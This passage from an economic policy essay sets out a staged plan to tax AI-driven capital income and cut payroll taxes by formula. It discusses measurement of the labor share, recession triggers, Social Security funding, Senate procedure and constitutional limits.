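| Step | Earliest start | Check before the next step | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure automated work | Year 1 | Two years of comparable data | Firms relabel AI as ordinary software |
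| End tax advantages for replacing people | Year 3 | Investment and hiring hold up | Firms disguise loans as leases |
| Charge a 2% tax | Year 4 | Revenue matches the forecast for two years | Revenue falls short while profits grow, or work moves abroad |
| Raise the tax and cut payroll tax by a formula | Year 6 | Each change raises what the formula predicts | Owners report profits as wages |
| Raise payments | Year 6 | The money has already come in | Rents rise as fast as the payments |

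For the first step, the Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, and 25% of establishments now do. But the bureau broadened the question in November 2025, so earlier answers aren't comparable. A government should settle its definitions before relying on them. Officials could also ask firms how much they spend on AI and compare the total with AI companies' reported sales. If sales doubled while reported spending stayed flat, firms would probably be recording AI spending as something else. They have less reason to do that if their taxes don't depend on what they report.

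The second step can keep the full write-offs of 2025 and end only the interest deduction that, combined with them, subsidizes machines bought with borrowed money.

The 2% tax is mainly a test. Owners of capital receive about 26% of output, so the tax would raise at most about $170 billion a year, or $500 per person. If receipts were far below that, Congress could find out why before it cut any labor taxes. Companies might, for example, be overpaying foreign affiliates for AI services. If call centers were moving abroad while still serving American customers, Congress would have to tax the imported service.

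In the fourth step, the formula could raise the new tax by two percentage points, and cut the 15.3% payroll tax by half a point, for every point the labor share falls below 53%. The next table applies this to today's GDP, assuming no profits escape the tax.

| Labor share | New tax | Payroll tax | New tax raises | Needed to replace lost labor taxes | Needed for the payroll tax cut | Left per person |
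|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2% | 15.3% | $0.17 trillion | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| 48% | 12% | 12.8% | $1.18 trillion | $0.23 trillion | $0.27 trillion | $2,000 |
| 43% | 22% | 10.3% | $2.43 trillion | $0.47 trillion | $0.50 trillion | $4,300 |

The plan would pay everyone $4,300 a year only after the labor share fell by another ten percentage points, roughly as much as it has fallen since 2001. That payment is about a third of what Yang promised each adult. A steeper formula would pay more, but the tax might drive away more of the profits it depends on.

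Cutting payroll tax would encourage a new kind of tax avoidance. Many business owners now report wages as profit because profit escapes payroll tax. Once profit was taxed more heavily than wages, they would have a reason to do the opposite and pay themselves enormous salaries. Congress could prevent this by keeping an ordinary income tax on high salaries, which means not taking Ellison's "instead" literally.

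The law must also specify which labor share it uses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of what self-employed people earn as labor income. The Commerce Department's measure, employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Agencies also revise their figures. The 52.8% figure was 52.9% when Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) reported it. Using a two-year average would keep such revisions from changing anyone's taxes much.

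A more serious weakness is that the labor share often rises at the start of a recession, because profits fall faster than pay. If companies do save automation layoffs for recessions, the formula could reduce the payments just as people lost their jobs. A second trigger, based on unemployment, could cover that case. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send payments automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. Congress could borrow for those payments, as it did in 2020.

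Politicians might also interfere with the statistics. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and political pressure on statisticians would be greater if the labor share determined everyone's taxes.

In the last step, the government could pay out no more than the tax had raised the previous year and save some for bad years. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, puts full employment ahead of cash payments and wants to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He has the better case in the early years, when $500 can't replace anybody's wage and schools and nursing homes need staff, but his case weakens if machines learn to do those jobs too.

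### Social Security and Congress

Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Social Security receives 12.4 percentage points of the 15.3% payroll tax and can pay benefits only from its own trust funds. Its trustees projected in 2025 that the retirement fund would run out in 2033, after which its income would cover 77% of benefits. If the five-point payroll tax cut in the table came entirely from Social Security's share, the program would lose about 40% of its payroll tax revenue.

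Congress can replace lost payroll tax revenue with general revenue, as it did in 2011 and 2012 when it cut workers' payroll tax by two percentage points. But Social Security benefits also depend on wages. People generally need about ten years of paid work to qualify for a pension, and the amount depends on their past earnings and on average wages across the country. Someone who never found a job because machines did the work would get no retirement pension of their own unless Congress changed the eligibility rules as well as the source of funding.

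Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Retirees defend their benefits partly because they feel they paid for them, and they might worry that a pension funded by a tax on machines would be easier to cut.

Senate procedure makes the swap harder. A tax bill can pass with a simple majority under a special budget process, but Senate rules keep changes to Social Security out of that process, so those changes normally need 60 votes. Congress could therefore pass the new tax and fail to pass the payroll tax cut. It could also schedule a tax and never collect it, as it did with a tax on expensive health insurance plans. Congress approved that tax in 2010 to start in 2018, postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could also postpone or repeal a formula.

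The Constitution also limits the choice of tax. It requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on robots. Income taxes are exempt, but owners could argue that a yearly tax on owning robots or computing power is not an income tax. Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 2 tax would face the same challenge.

The Internal Revenue Service, which would have to collect the new tax, lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025 and has never run a value-added tax. Most states tax wages too, and they would need new revenue of their own or a share of the federal money.

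Voters might welcome a tax on AI. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development in the November midterms. But those voters were trying to keep data centers out, and Ellison's universal income needs as many machines as possible to tax.
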